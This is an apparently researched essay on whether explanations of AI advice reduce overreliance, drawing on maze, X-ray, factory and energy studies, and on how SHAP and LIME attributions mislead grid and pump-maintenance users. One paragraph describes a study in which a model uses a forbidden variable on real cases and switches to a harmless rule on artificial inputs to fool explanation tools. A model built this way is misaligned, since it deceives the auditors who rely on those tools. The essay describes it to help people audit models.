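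Checking an AI's answer takes time and concentration. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of checking, often without being aware of it. In their view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easier, but does little if reading it takes as much work as solving the problem alone.

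### A rule for when checking pays

The cost account fits in one line. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance, as the person sees it, that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check will find the error, L is the loss the person avoids by finding it, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer believes 5% of the tool's diagnoses are wrong. A check takes 4 minutes and finds 60% of the errors, and a wrong repair means 200 minutes of rework. On average, a check then saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6 minutes of rework, more than the 4 minutes it takes. If a fluent explanation lowers the engineer's estimate of the error rate to 2%, the expected saving falls to 2.4 minutes and checking no longer seems worthwhile. But if the explanation also shows the engineer where to look and cuts the check to 1 minute, checking is worthwhile again.

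Both accounts can be true, because a competence signal works by lowering p. With a 4-minute check, the engineer should stop checking once errors seem rarer than 1 in 30. With a 1-minute check, the threshold is 1 in 120. An explanation that shortens the check to 1 minute could make the tool seem five times as reliable, and the engineer would still have reason to check.

The engineer's estimate of p may also be wrong. If 5% of the diagnoses really are wrong, an engineer who stops checking loses 2 minutes per diagnosis on average, and is unlikely to notice such a small loss in everyday work.

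For a grid operator, L can be very large, which seems to justify checking every time. But a breach of the N-1 rule usually goes unnoticed, so an operator could approve several bad switching actions and come to feel that little is at stake.

### Making errors easy to see

Earlier results on explanations had mostly been unfavorable. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), in which Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues used tasks that people and the AI performed about equally well. This matters because when an AI is much better than the person, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise accuracy, even blind trust. In these tasks, people who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer. The explanations seemed to make people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. In one task, reading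 comprehension, reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage.

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes so that they could vary that effort. Online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so the explanation always contained proof of the error.

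Highlighting made no reliable difference in small mazes of 10 by 10 squares or medium ones of 25 by 25. In large mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy. The effort-based account predicts this pattern. A small maze is so easy to solve that a highlighted path saves almost no effort, but in a large one, following the path is far quicker than searching for the exit.

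Another 170 people received the path in words, as a list of steps such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the same path highlighted, and about as many as people with no explanation. Both explanations gave the same route through a wall, but people who received the words had to trace each step on the maze to find the error.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make the error impossible to miss by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But with a group this small, that result would occur about one time in twenty even if 18% of people would accept such an error.

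In a further experiment with 114 people and large mazes, the researchers varied the reward for a correct answer. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was 50 cents than when it was 1 cent. The larger reward raised L in the rule.

The result for written directions counts against the competence-signal account, which predicts that any explanation will make people more likely to accept the AI's answer. But it is a weak test, because a list of turns does not make the AI seem knowledgeable, and the researchers had removed features that might affect trust, such as a human-like name for the AI or information about its accuracy. A paragraph of engineering reasons from a language model could have a different effect.

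In a control room, the closest equivalent to the blue path is probably a simulation result. Beside a recommended switching action, the screen could list every line that would be overloaded after the loss of a single element, with the worst at the top. The operator could then reject a bad action in seconds, if the simulation covers the limit the action breaks. If the screen instead showed which measurements most influenced the recommendation, the operator would still have to work out whether the action was safe.

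### Hard to check and hard to decide

Many professional judgements are hard because the evidence fits several answers, whereas a maze has one correct exit that anyone who works long enough will find. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on such judgements in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* and found nearly the reverse of the maze result.

The study's 200 online participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five, including physician and surgeon. All of them saw an AI model's suggested answers for some biographies, and 97 also saw the words that had most influenced each suggestion, which the researchers identified with LIME. The researchers had picked 14 biographies that the model got wrong. Each participant answered nine of these without AI and saw the other five with the model's wrong suggestion, mixed in with 14 biographies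 for which its suggestion was correct.

Based on these unaided answers, a biography counted as easy if more than 80% of people chose the same profession and as hard if fewer than 60% did. This measures how much people agreed, not whether they were right, so a biography with an obvious but wrong answer also counted as easy.

People accepted more wrong suggestions as the decisions became harder. On easy biographies, those who saw explanations in the form of highlighted words accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies the group with explanations accepted slightly more.

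The evidence for this pattern is moderate. The pattern was statistically significant when the researchers analysed acceptance across the whole range of difficulty. When they grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared the answers in each group with those people gave without AI, they found no significant difference between participants with and without explanations at any level. Even on easy biographies, where explanations reduced the harm from wrong advice, both sets of participants accepted the wrong answer more often than people chose it without AI.

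The two experiments varied different parts of the rule. A larger maze makes checking take more effort, which a good explanation can reduce. An ambiguous biography lowers d, because a person who can't tell from the text whether it describes a physician or a surgeon may read every highlighted word and still not see that the AI is wrong. If d in the engineer's case fell from 0.6 to 0.3, a check would save only 3 minutes on average but take 4, so it would no longer be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues link their result to an argument by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer.

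Energy decisions include both kinds of difficulty. Checking whether a switching action respects the N-1 rule is laborious but gives a definite answer, at least for the limits the software can calculate. A rise in vibration and motor temperature may fit a worn bearing, a clogged intake or a faulty sensor, and a list of influential readings won't show which it is. The building manager's forecast is different because nothing on the screen can confirm tomorrow's consumption. The manager can only check whether the inputs are right and whether the number is plausible.

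Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) conclude in a position paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, that users need something other than explanations. They want qualified experts to test a system's predictions systematically against established knowledge and real outcomes. Such testing could give the engineer a sound value for p that a fluent explanation would influence less, but the engineer still would not know which of next week's diagnoses is wrong.

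### True reasons for a wrong conclusion

The best comparison of written and visual explanations comes from medicine. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each examine 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The participants were trained to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was present.

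Each participant saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap that marked the areas it was based on, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. Three radiologists had judged whether each suggestion was right and, separately, how much of each explanation was correct.

Participants' accuracy across all the images did not differ significantly among the four displays, but this average hid a difference when the AI was wrong. In those cases, participants with written explanations were right 6.2 percentage points less often than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less often than those with both.

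The written explanations did the most harm when they were largely correct but the AI's suggestion was wrong. In those cases, people agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points more often than when they had no explanation. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the radiologists rated its explanation highly. An energy tool could mislead an engineer in the same way. For example, it could correctly report that a pump's vibration and motor temperature have risen together and that worn bearings often cause this, when the real cause is a clogged intake.

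Written explanations also made people more willing to accept correct advice when the explanation contained many errors. In these cases, participants did 6.6 percentage points better with text than with a heatmap. The quality of the explanation affected accuracy less for text than for the two displays that included a heatmap. The competence-signal account predicts this, since people who react to the presence of an explanation will pay less attention to its flaws.

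But participants don't seem to have skipped the text. They took 36 seconds per image without an explanation and about 43 with a written one. They also had to rate how useful each explanation was, which encouraged them to read it. They may have read it mainly for support, or lacked the expertise to see where it went wrong. The times don't show which, but they suggest that getting people to spend longer on an explanation is not enough to make them notice its errors.

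Text combined with a heatmap gave the best results when sound explanations accompanied correct suggestions and poor explanations accompanied wrong ones. The heatmap may have given participants something to compare with the text. If the text described fluid at the base of the lung but the heatmap marked another area, participants could see the mismatch. For the pump, the equivalent would be to show a written diagnosis next to the sensor curves it mentions.

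### Trust and responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), tried to find out why people accept wrong advice, which the X-ray experiment did not measure. They used a laboratory-style task unrelated to energy. Their 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw a SHAP explanation of the AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the input data so that the AI was wrong half the time.

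On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one about 0.6 times, so the advice did more harm than good.

After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who saw explanations rated it as more transparent. Participants who found the AI more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible, and higher ratings of competence and responsibility were each associated with more harmful switches.

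However, among people who trusted the AI equally and saw it as equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. In the researchers' statistical model, this association is −0.255, and the paths through trust and responsibility add up to +0.428. The total is +0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches overall.

Responsibility also affects checking, separately from the competence signal. A person who thinks the AI is partly responsible for the outcome will count only part of the loss in the checking rule. If the engineer counts only half of the 200 minutes of rework as his own problem, a check seems to save 3 minutes instead of 6, so he skips it even though p has not changed.

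However, the experiment does not establish that explanations cause more errors in this way. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, but they measured trust and responsibility after the task rather than varying them. Participants who had often switched to the AI's answer might have rated it as competent to justify their choices. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was weak, at 0.105. In a sample of 200, it would have to reach about 0.14 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The stakes were also low, and the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than any tool a utility would keep in service.

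### Experts who did better with explanations

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from manufacturing. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland who knew the products and had quality-control experience. Each worker inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and approved or rejected each one. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. About half also saw a heatmap that marked the suspected defect.

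The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays, 7 of which contained a lesion. The table shows the results of both experiments, with the researchers' figures converted into overreliance and underreliance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty cases that people caught and the share of normal cases that they passed.

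| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Overreliance rate | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Underreliance rate | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |

For the factory workers, heatmaps reduced both kinds of error without adding time, as both groups spent about 5 seconds per board. A heatmap suits this task because it shows the worker where to look, and a missing component is easy to see there. Checking therefore takes little effort and usually gives a clear answer.

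The radiologists also became more accurate, but only because they rejected far fewer correct predictions. They accepted somewhat more wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues had expected explanations to help experts overrule wrong predictions, but this did not happen among the radiologists, possibly because a faint shadow on an X-ray is more ambiguous than a missing component. A radiologist who looks at the marked area may still be unsure.

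When an AI is usually right, a gain in overall accuracy can hide an increase in overreliance. The AI here was right on about 45 of the 50 X-rays. At the rates in the table, a radiologist with only the score would get about 35.5 images right, and one with the heatmap about 39.5. The heatmap adds about 4.4 right answers where the AI is correct and removes about 0.3 where it is wrong. This trade-off was good for lesions, since radiologists caught 90.4% of them with or without the heatmap. It could be a bad one in a control room, where accepting the AI's errors can do far more harm.

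The factory result is limited evidence about overreliance because the AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only about 5 of the 200 boards. The fall from 13.6% to 3.1% therefore depends on how workers handled those five images. Workers might find other errors harder to spot, for instance if the heatmap marked a harmless reflection that looked like damage.

In the energy sector, the result probably applies best to visual inspection, such as looking for cracked insulators in drone photographs of power lines. It is less relevant to switching actions or forecasts, where the operator can't confirm the advice by glancing at a marked spot.

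### Three energy specialists

The most recent energy evidence comes from *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of explaining forecasts of a building's hourly electricity consumption. One was a dashboard with SHAP charts and sliders for trying out other inputs. The other was a chat tool in which a language model reads the user's question, runs the appropriate analysis of the forecasting model and reports the result.

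Three specialists with 10 to 20 years in the energy sector answered five questions with the dashboard and five with the chat tool. They had to find a prediction, the input that contributed most to it, the effect of an indoor temperature of 20 degrees, the size of the model's error, and another example of how the prediction could change. They got 14 of 15 answers right (93%) with the dashboard and all 15 right with the chat tool.

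All three gave the chat tool the top rating for ease of use and said they would use it again. But they had all used the dashboard first, so they already knew what kind of question to expect. Krjutškov and colleagues acknowledge both this limitation and the small sample.

Testing with three people can show that a tool is usable and can reveal common problems. If a screen would confuse half of all specialists, the chance that it confuses at least one of the three is 87.5%, but if it would confuse only one in ten, the chance falls to 27%. Their unanimous preference for the chat tool is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because all three would choose it one time in eight even if specialists in general were evenly divided between the tools.

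The study did not test overreliance, because participants only had to look up information to answer the questions, and a larger sample would not have changed that. A specialist could answer every question correctly and still accept every bad forecast. Krjutškov and colleagues interpret the moderate trust ratings, between 3 and 5 out of 5, as healthy caution, but the ratings can't confirm this because nobody had to decide whether to act on a forecast.

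Asking people which explanations they prefer is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch the AI's errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked online participants to judge whether meals exceeded a given fat content, helped by a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some explanations showed similar meals with known fat content, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People spotted the AI's errors better when they saw similar meals, but they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. The clinicians in the X-ray study likewise ranked text alone highest on average, although it left them more susceptible to wrong advice than text with a heatmap.

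The chat tool also adds a possible source of error that the dashboard doesn't have, because the language model can misinterpret the question. In tests on two sets of 100 sample questions, the best model called exactly the right functions for 94% of one set and 93% of the other. When it calls the wrong one, the user may receive an accurate answer to a question they didn't ask. The tool reduces this risk by displaying a sentence that describes its next step, for example predicting consumption for a certain hour and explaining which inputs mattered most. The sentence is quick to read and can help the user catch a misinterpreted question, but it can't show them that a forecast is wrong.

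The researchers would have learned more if they had shown each specialist a forecast for the morning of a public holiday and asked whether to cool the building in advance. The forecasting model mainly uses indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and earlier consumption, so it may not recognise a holiday. Three decisions would be too few to estimate an overreliance rate, but the chat logs would show what each specialist asked before deciding.

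## How feature-attribution explanations mislead

The three energy specialists who tested the building forecasts read the SHAP charts almost without error. But a reader can understand such a chart and still draw the wrong conclusion, because SHAP and LIME show which inputs affected a model's output, while an engineer usually wants to know what happened on the grid or in the pump.

### How SHAP divides up a forecast

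SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the model's inputs, and the payout is the difference between the forecast being explained and the model's average forecast. The calculation starts with every input unknown, so the output is the average forecast. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs, and an input's SHAP value is the average of the changes it made.

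In symbols, with n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the output when only those inputs are known. The second bracket is the change from adding i, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The values always add up:

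forecast = average forecast + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Agarwal, Walker and colleagues (2022) apply the same sum to diagnoses of cooling-water pumps in *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption in Nuclear Power Plants*. Their model scores each possible condition of the pump. A positive SHAP value means a reading raised the score for that condition, and a negative one means it pointed to another condition. With 5 readings, the software has to find the output for 32 sets of known inputs. With 30 readings, it would need more than a billion, so SHAP values are usually estimates.

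Computing v(S) is awkward because most models can't run with an input missing. The software has to substitute values for the missing input, and different choices can give different explanations of the same forecast.

### Two weather stations

Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand from scaled temperatures at two weather stations, x₁ and x₂. The two readings are always equal, and both are now 1. Training produced the formula f = 100·x₁ megawatts, which doesn't use station 2. The baseline for both stations is 0.

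The software can replace a missing temperature with the baseline, regardless of the other station's reading, or infer it from the other station, since the two always agree. The table shows the output in megawatts for each set of known inputs, followed by the SHAP values.

| | Baseline fills the gap | Other station fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither station known | 0 | 0 |
| Only station 1 known | 100 | 100 |
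| Only station 2 known | 0 | 100 |
| Both known | 100 | 100 |
| SHAP value of station 1 | 100 | 50 |
| SHAP value of station 2 | 0 | 50 |

Two inputs can be revealed in only two orders. If missing readings are replaced with baseline values, revealing station 1 adds 100 in either order and revealing station 2 adds nothing. If a missing reading is inferred from the other station, whichever station is revealed first adds 100, because its reading also reveals the other's. Each station therefore adds 100 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of 50.

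The forecast is 100 megawatts in both cases, but the two splits lead an engineer to expect different things when a sensor fails. Suppose the sensor at station 2 fails and reads 0. An engineer who saw the 50–50 split would expect the forecast to drop by half, but it wouldn't change. If the sensor at station 1 failed instead, the same engineer would expect half the forecast to remain, but it would drop to zero. An engineer who saw the 100–0 split would have predicted both outcomes, but might also think that the weather at station 2 is unrelated to demand, although its readings are as good a guide as station 1's.

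Training could also have produced a different formula. As long as the stations agree, 50·x₁ + 50·x₂ and 300·x₁ − 200·x₂ give the same forecasts as 100·x₁. If SHAP replaces a missing reading with the baseline, it gives the stations 50 and 50 for the first alternative and 300 and −200 for the second, as if warm weather at station 2 cut demand by 200 megawatts. If it replaces the missing reading with the other station's, all three formulas get 50 and 50, so a reader can't tell from the chart which one the model uses.

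Pump readings also move together. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) plot the temperature of a motor's inboard bearing against that of its windings. The two are roughly 100 degrees apart but follow similar trends, so the credit each gets for a diagnosis depends partly on how the software fills in missing values.

### Compared with what?

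A SHAP value is one feature's contribution to the difference between a forecast and a baseline, and the display may not show which baseline it uses. Suppose the forecast for a building on an August afternoon is 1,000 kilowatts. That is 200 above a yearly average of 800, and SHAP will probably attribute most of the difference to outdoor temperature. It is only 20 above an average August afternoon of 980, and temperature may account for almost none of that. A manager who wants to know why today's load is higher than yesterday's needs the August baseline, because a chart based on the yearly average will mostly show the effect of summer.

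The same problem can affect pump diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues found that the temperature of the motor's outboard bearing was higher in summer, so it may reflect the weather more than the motor's condition. If the baseline covers the whole year, hot weather alone could give a healthy pump a large attribution for bearing temperature in July.

The baseline also depends on how developers select their training data. Walker and colleagues (2023) had 174,413 hourly records of healthy pumps and 46,289 of pumps with a common blockage. If a model's average score matches the share of blocked pumps in the data, its baseline is about 21%. Developers often remove healthy records until the two groups are the same size, as Walker and colleagues did in some tests, and the baseline then rises to 50%. For a diagnosis with a score of 95%, the explanation would divide 74 percentage points among the readings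 in the first case and 45 in the second. The evidence would look much stronger in the first case, although the score is the same.

### How LIME fits a simple model

LIME does not divide up the output. It describes how the model behaves near one case, in five steps:

1. Take the case to be explained, such as the current readings from a pump.
2. Create many random variants of it.
3. Run the model on each variant.
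4. Give more weight to the variants that are closest to the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the results.

The weights of the simple model are the explanation. Agarwal and colleagues write the procedure as a search for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f near the case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. A variant z at distance D from the original case x gets the weight

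π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

The width σ determines which variants count as "near" the case being explained. Suppose a model diagnoses a blockage whenever the cooling water warms by 16 °F or more as it passes through, and the current rise is 15 °F. If nearly all the weight goes to variants within half a degree, the model diagnoses no blockage in any of them, and LIME gives the temperature rise no importance. With a width of several degrees, many of the variants cross the threshold, and the same reading becomes the main reason for the diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues warn that LIME may not be useful when a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, as this one is.

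The explanation also depends on chance. If 3% of the variants cross the threshold, a run with 100 variants will have three crossings on average, but one run might have one and the next five. An engineer who reloads the page could then see a different explanation for the same pump. With 5,000 variants, the number of crossings will usually be between about 126 and 174, so the explanation is much steadier. Using more variants reduces the randomness but does not show which width is right.

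### Inputs that never occur

Randomly varied inputs can combine readings in ways that no real pump would, such as very hot windings with almost no current. SHAP creates similar combinations when it replaces omitted readings with baseline values. The explanation then depends partly on the model's output for conditions absent from its training data.

Models can be badly wrong in conditions unlike their training data. In a 2023 report, Walker and colleagues trained several models to predict the temperature of a motor's windings, using only records in which the cooling water warmed by 15 °F or less. They then tested the models on 972 records above that limit. Each prediction came with a range that should have contained the true temperature 95% of the time. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the range contained it for 43% of the test records closest to the training data and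 4% of those farthest away. Another model's ranges contained the true temperature for almost all the farthest records, but only because they were too wide to be useful.

The test measured predictions, not explanations, and real readings outside the training range differ from artificial ones. Still, it shows why a line fitted to such outputs may be a poor guide to how the model makes predictions for a normal pump.

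LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020, with examples from outside energy, that a model can use a forbidden variable to decide real cases and switch to a harmless rule whenever an input looks artificial. The explanations then often point to the harmless rule. A utility that buys a model therefore can't rely on attribution charts alone to find out what the model uses.

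### When methods disagree

Feature-attribution methods can give conflicting explanations even for a model that was not designed to mislead. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared popular methods and interviewed data scientists. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and the data scientists had no principled way to choose between them. This work also comes from outside the energy sector.

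Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a building's cooling adds 20 kilowatts for each degree above 20 °C, until every unit runs at full power at 35 °C. The forecast for tomorrow is 38 °C. SHAP, using a 20 °C day as its baseline, attributes 300 kilowatts to temperature. LIME, using variants within two degrees of the forecast, attributes nothing to it, because a slightly cooler or warmer day would need just as much power.

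A manager should use the SHAP value to see why tomorrow's forecast consumption is so high, and the LIME value to see whether the forecast would fall if the day were a degree cooler. If the screen labels both numbers "importance of temperature", the manager can't tell which one to use for which question.

### Symptoms and causes

Neither method shows what caused an event. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) describe engineers who give a model's users a ranked list of influential variables and consider that a sufficient explanation. The users, including energy traders, take these variables to be causes and want to know what would happen if they changed something. According to Paterakis and colleagues, this can lead to wrong decisions even when the model is technically sound. They draw partly on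 their own projects and do not measure how often this happens.

A feature with a high attribution is easy to mistake for the cause of a fault. In a pump diagnosis, for example, debris may block the tubes that carry cooling water, so less water gets through and each litre picks up more heat. The temperature rise is a symptom of the blockage, and a good model will give it a high attribution. Running the plant at reduced power would lower the temperature rise and make the model's output look healthier, but it would leave the debris in the tubes.

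Most people can see that a high attribution for the day of the week in a demand forecast doesn't mean that the day directly causes the demand. The distinction is harder to see with bearing temperature, which can be a symptom of one fault and a cause of the next.

### VIPER at the Salem plant

Idaho National Laboratory has published more detail than most developers about how attributions look in practice. It built VIPER, the pump tool from the maintenance example, with the utility PSEG, using data from PSEG's Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The plant uses river water to cool its condensers, which turn steam from the turbines back into water. Grass and debris collect in the waterbox, the chamber where river water enters the condenser tubes. This is called waterbox fouling, and it is the common blockage in the pump data.

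Fouling is expensive, even though the system isn't safety equipment. In July 2018, the temperature rise across one waterbox increased from 14 to 16 °F, and the pump motor's current from 231 to 245 amps. After staff cleaned the box in August, the plant's output rose by 30 to 40 megawatts, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

VIPER shows the current readings, a diagnosis with a confidence level, and the expected trend for the next 24 hours. Users can choose between LIME and SHAP to see which readings mattered most, and can compare each reading with its history. VIPER can also use a language model to describe its charts.

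LIME's explanations in VIPER use ranges of values. In an example fouling diagnosis from the 2023 report, the main reason was a temperature rise above 14.59 °F. LIME put the motor current between 46.52 and 258.61 amps, which Walker and colleagues describe as acceptable. The 231 and 245 amps from the 2018 case both fall within that range. With ranges this wide, the explanation would describe the current the same way before and during the fouling, even though a rising current is one of the main symptoms of fouling.

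### Four scenarios with known answers

Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested VIPER on four past cases in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*. By then the tool had three models: a random forest, a neural network, and a support vector model, which draws a boundary between conditions. Each could identify a healthy pump, waterbox fouling or a fault in the diffuser, the part of a pump that guides water away from the spinning blades.

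| True condition | Random forest | Support vector model | Neural network | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Waterbox fouling | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Diffuser fault | Right | Wrong (fouling) | Right | Right |
| Waterbox fouling | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The majority vote was right in three of the four cases. Using the most confident model's diagnosis would have been right in all four, mainly because the neural network was confident and correct. But four selected cases are weak evidence of which rule is better, because a rule that is right 60% of the time would get all four right about one time in eight.

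In the diffuser case, an engineer who saw the split vote would probably open the explanations. For the random forest, LIME ranked the temperature of the inboard bearing first, as strong evidence for a diffuser fault. For the neural network, it ranked the rise in water temperature first, but as evidence against a diffuser fault. The model still diagnosed one because its other readings outweighed that evidence. The support vector model also relied most on the temperature rise, but diagnosed fouling. The neural network therefore shared its top reading with the model it disagreed with and not with the random forest, which gave the same diagnosis. Walker and colleagues add that the engineer can't compare the size of the bars across models.

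The historical views don't show which model is right either. One shows that the temperature rise was unusually high, which fits fouling. Another counts how often each condition occurred at each bearing temperature in the past, and the current reading falls where diffuser faults were common. Walker and colleagues use this second view to explain why the random forest was right, but they already knew the correct diagnosis. An engineer who looked at the water temperature first would have had a good reason to side with the wrong model.

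The bearing evidence may also be weaker than it looks. The 2023 report lists only 502 hourly records of diffuser faults, or about three weeks of data. If most came from one spell of weather, the random forest could have learned the bearing temperatures typical of that weather rather than of the fault. LIME would still correctly identify bearing temperature as the driver of the diagnosis. The historical chart would appear to confirm this, but only because it uses the same records as the model.

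VIPER has two features that could provide a more independent check, but neither worked well here. The first tests whether new readings resemble the training data. It marked all four cases as unusual, including the two that every model got right, so the engineer could not have used it to decide which diagnosis to doubt. Walker and colleagues suggest that the number of variables or the scarcity of fault records may be the cause. The second is a detector trained only on healthy pumps, which should flag anything abnormal. It had moderate success with fouling but missed every instance of the diffuser fault.

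### A good reason for a wrong diagnosis

In the last and most troubling scenario, the pump's waterbox was fouled, but the random forest and the support vector model both missed it, so the majority vote was wrong. LIME ranked the rise in water temperature first for all three models.

An experienced engineer would check the temperature rise first, so seeing it at the top of the list would suggest that the model diagnoses pumps sensibly. Yet it topped the list for the correct diagnosis and for both wrong ones. The ranking doesn't show whether the model's conclusion is right. To find out, the engineer has to judge whether the rise is high enough to mean fouling, which the tool was supposed to do.

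A broken sensor at the top of a feature-attribution list would reveal an error. But if a model gives the wrong weights to the right readings, the list can look much the same as it would for a correct diagnosis.

### What attributions are good for

Developers have a better case for using attributions than operators do. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME in 2016, deliberately trained an image classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on the snow. After the students in the experiment saw these explanations, more of them identified the problem and fewer trusted the classifier.

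An energy company could find similar faults. The −200 megawatts for the second weather station would mislead a grid operator but help a developer. A negative value for warm weather in summer suggests that the model is using one of two nearly identical inputs to offset the other, and its forecasts could be badly wrong if the stations' readings ever diverged. The developer could remove one station and retrain the model.

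Developers can compare hundreds of attributions with known outcomes, while an operator usually has one case, no confirmed answer and limited time. Evidence that attributions help developers debug a model therefore doesn't show that attributions help operators decide whether to accept the model's advice.

Developers can also test an explanation by changing the top-ranked reading and checking whether the output moves as the chart implies. In the weather example, changing station 2 alone would have no effect, so anyone who had taken the 50–50 split as a guide to the formula would see the mistake. A stricter test uses simulated data in which the developer has planted a fault and knows which readings should reveal it. Krjutškov and colleagues ran neither test in their building experiment.

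Another option is a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. In their 2023 report, Walker and colleagues compared six types of model on the fouling data, and a linear model did only slightly worse than a neural network when tested on randomly selected records. But a linear model can still be hard to interpret. For example, 300·x₁ − 200·x₂ is linear, but someone who reads its weights as effects of the weather will make the same mistake as someone who reads the SHAP chart that way.

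### What VIPER's user studies measured

The VIPER project asked people about the tool in four studies between 2022 and 2024. In the first, by Agarwal and colleagues, two of the analysts who monitor the plant's equipment each saw six scenarios, which combined a diagnosis of healthy or fouled with low, medium or high confidence. For each scenario, they recommended either doing maintenance or delaying it. They were cautious, and they trusted the model enough to recommend maintenance only once between them.

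The researchers wanted to isolate trust in the model, so they left out the extra data analysts would normally use to make their own diagnosis. This makes sense for measuring willingness to follow advice, but the study could not show whether analysts catch a wrong diagnosis, because the analysts had little to check it against.

In 2023, the researchers showed a reduced version of VIPER at a nuclear engineering conference and surveyed 32 people. Probably few or none of them were the maintenance analysts VIPER is meant for. Twenty-eight agreed that the chart of important readings made them more comfortable with the recommendation, but only 7 said they would trust the model over their own conclusion if the two conflicted. The survey measured attitudes towards a demonstration and did not test what people would decide when given a wrong diagnosis.

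The participants in the two 2024 studies were closer to the intended users. At an innovation fair held by PSEG, up to 24 employees answered questions after a two-to-five-minute demonstration, without using VIPER themselves. The researchers asked what information was missing or unnecessary, which maintenance symbol they preferred, and what to study next. Most thought nothing on the screen was unnecessary, and several wanted more information, such as an estimate of the time left before a failure.

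In the other study, seven people with some experience of maintenance work or maintenance software explored VIPER remotely for 30 to 60 minutes while a researcher operated it for them. They rated its ease of use, their workload and their own situation awareness. In the chemical-plant experiment, such self-ratings did not reveal the gap in awareness among AI users. When asked, six of the seven VIPER participants correctly stated the model's current diagnosis, which shows that the screen was readable.

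Most of the seven also said they used the table of important readings to verify the diagnosis. Walker and colleagues count this as a success because they designed the table for that purpose. But the table describes the model that made the diagnosis. It can show that the diagnosis depended on the water temperature, not that the waterbox is fouled. To confirm fouling, the user needs evidence from outside the model, such as an inspection or the inlet pressure, which staff at Salem measured by hand.

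None of the four studies reports how often people accepted a wrong diagnosis. The 2023 report proposed an experiment in which participants would make 12 maintenance decisions, some with the model's recommendation and some without. The main measure would be how confident they felt, with speed and accuracy as additional measures. Walker and colleagues argue that higher confidence with the model would indicate better decisions, but a convincing wrong recommendation can also raise confidence. Accuracy would be the better main measure, provided some recommendations were wrong.

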